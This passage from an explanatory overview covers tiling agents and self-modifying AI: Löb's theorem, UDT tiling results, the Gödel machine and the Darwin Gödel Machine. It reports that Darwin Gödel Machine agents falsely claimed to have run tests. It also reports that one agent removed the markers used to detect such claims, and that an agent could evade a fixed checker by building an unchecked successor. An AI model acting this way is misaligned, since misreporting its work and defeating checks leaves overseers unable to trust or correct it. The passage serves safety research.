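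Participants in the December 2013 workshop discussed a simpler idea of Weaver's. An agent may take an action if it proves that the action is safe, or that its safety is provable, or that the provability of its safety is provable, and so on. This lets the agent use results from other machines. Suppose a theorem prover that also uses T displays a lemma p, and the agent can prove that p implies that b is safe. By checking how the machine works, the agent can prove □p, meaning that p is provable in T. It can then prove □(b → G), meaning that the safety of b is provable, which is enough under the relaxed rule.

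However, if the machine displays every sentence that passes the relaxed test, the agent can infer only that p has some number of boxes in front of it, and it cannot act without knowing that number. The relaxed rule also does not help a Σ1-sound agent approve successors, because every sentence the rule accepts is already a theorem of T, as with Parikh's rule from □p to p.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

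In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that probabilistic agents would tile. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove some first tiling results for such agents, which they describe as sketches. Their agents choose actions by *expected utility*, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. One agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it has the opportunity.

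The agents follow Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. A later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once, meaning a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that the value of a policy depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that includes rewriting, there is then an equally good one in which the agent only pretends to rewrite itself and later behaves as the rewritten agent would have. So UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. This result involves little trust, because a single computation has already chosen everything the later agent will do.

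The original version, UDT 1.0, chooses each response separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from the paper, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and chooses again after being told that this is its second turn. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice was red, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and green only $2. It may therefore press red twice even though pressing green twice pays more, which would give it a reason to rewrite itself.

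One of the theorems simply assumes that the agent never faces problems like this, and Demski and colleagues admit that it then trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". Their main theorem replaces this with five assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A rewrite changes the response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force a further rewrite. |
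| Fine-Grained Fairness | A rewrite has the same expected value as pretending to rewrite and later taking the forced action anyway. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | If the later choice is the best one according to the agent's own joint calculation, the agent expects at least as much as from the best pair of actions it could specify now. |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the best later action, judged alone, is also part of the best pair. |
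| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though not which action this will produce. |

By the fairness assumption, a rewrite is worth no more than the best pair of actions in which the first, taken now, is not a rewrite and the second is taken later. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent can expect the value of that pair without specifying the second action, provided that its later self chooses that action. The last two assumptions imply that it will. Some action that is not a rewrite is therefore at least as good as any rewrite. This argument meets the Vingean principle because the agent need not know what it will do later.

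However, Faith in Joint Argmax comes close to violating that principle. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The agent must also form expectations about its own expectations, which requires something like the probabilistic reflection principle. And the theorem excludes rewrites that lead to further rewrites, and those matter most for a long line of successors.

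A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice by up to ε. This error doesn't grow in the proof, so no rewrite looks better than staying unchanged by more than ε. The advantage of rewriting disappears only if the agent reduces ε to 0 as it learns and the bound holds for every rewrite it might consider.

Demski and colleagues hope to replace these idealised probabilities with a version of logical induction. But UDT relies on the agent's initial probabilities, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost arbitrary. The agent should therefore behave as if it had learned from later calculations whenever that would help. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished *Bayesian Logical Induction* supplies part of what is needed by treating changes in the market's prices as ordinary learning from observations. Demski and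 colleagues conjecture that some further conditions would give a tiling theorem, but have not proved one.

### Proved rewrites and tested rewrites

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, environment, initial program and utility function. While the machine works on its tasks, it searches for a proof that switching to some new program now has higher expected utility than continuing the search. When it finds one, it switches. Schmidhuber argues that such a switch is globally optimal relative to the axioms, because continuing the search includes the option of finding a better program later.

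Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. How far Löb's theorem restricts it depends on the rewrite. If a faster subroutine lets the machine finish a task before a deadline, it may be able to calculate the benefit directly. But if the benefit of a new proof searcher lies in the further rewrites it will find, the machine must establish that those rewrites will be good. If the new searcher uses the same axioms, the machine must rely on its own theory proving only true statements.

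Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu, Robert Lange and Jeff Clune replaced proofs with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, which at first contains only one. Each agent is a program that uses a fixed language model to edit code, and the system repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
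2. The parent examines records of its failures on coding tasks and modifies its own code.
3. The system tests the resulting child on a set of coding tasks.
4. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The agents had added better editing tools and ways to compare several attempted solutions. Versions of the system without self-modification or without the archive did worse.

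Löb's theorem does not affect this process, because no agent has to prove anything about its children. A bad child does less harm than a bad rewrite of a Gödel machine, since its parent stays in the archive. But the scores only measure how well an agent did on the tasks it attempted. If an agent does something disastrous in one task out of 10,000, a test with 200 independent tasks has about a 2% chance of revealing it.

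Agents can also raise their scores without improving at what the test is supposed to measure. Zhang and colleagues found that some agents claimed to have run software tests that they had never run. When the researchers rewarded agents for avoiding such false claims, one agent raised its score by removing the markers used to detect those claims, without fixing the problem.

### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

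Critics of this research object that a real machine can never be certain of its conclusions, because its hardware or software may contain errors. It would have to treat another machine's results, and perhaps its own, as only probable, so Löb's argument would no longer apply in its original form.

Its defenders reply that a machine can still reason deductively about a successor's program, even if it is uncertain about the hardware that will run it. They also argue that a long series of rewrites requires more confidence than ordinary judgement can supply. If each rewrite independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous error, the chance of getting through a million rewrites without one is only about 37%. This is a reason to want very reliable checks, but it does not imply that the machine must prove its own theory sound. For instance, proving that a new program does exactly what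 the old one did does not require assuming that the theory is sound.

A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, suggests keeping one level of the system, the learning algorithm, fixed. The AI it produces could still become very powerful. The commenter expects this might make it easier to argue that the AI will have desirable properties, though the full obstacle may still matter for an AI that rewrites itself until it reaches superintelligence.

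Proof-based agents can use the same idea. For example, a fixed checker might have to approve every outward action, while the agent may rewrite everything except the checker. A rewrite then needs only a proof that the checker stays in place. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the agent does not have to prove that whatever the checker approves is safe. However, the designers have to trust the checker's theory. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine likewise cannot change the language model or the procedure that selects parents.

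This only works if the agent cannot bypass its checker. An agent that may not alter its checker could still build a separate machine without one. To prevent this, the checker would have to treat building that machine as an outward action and require a proof that it is safe. If the new machine also acts on proofs in T, the agent faces the original obstacle again.
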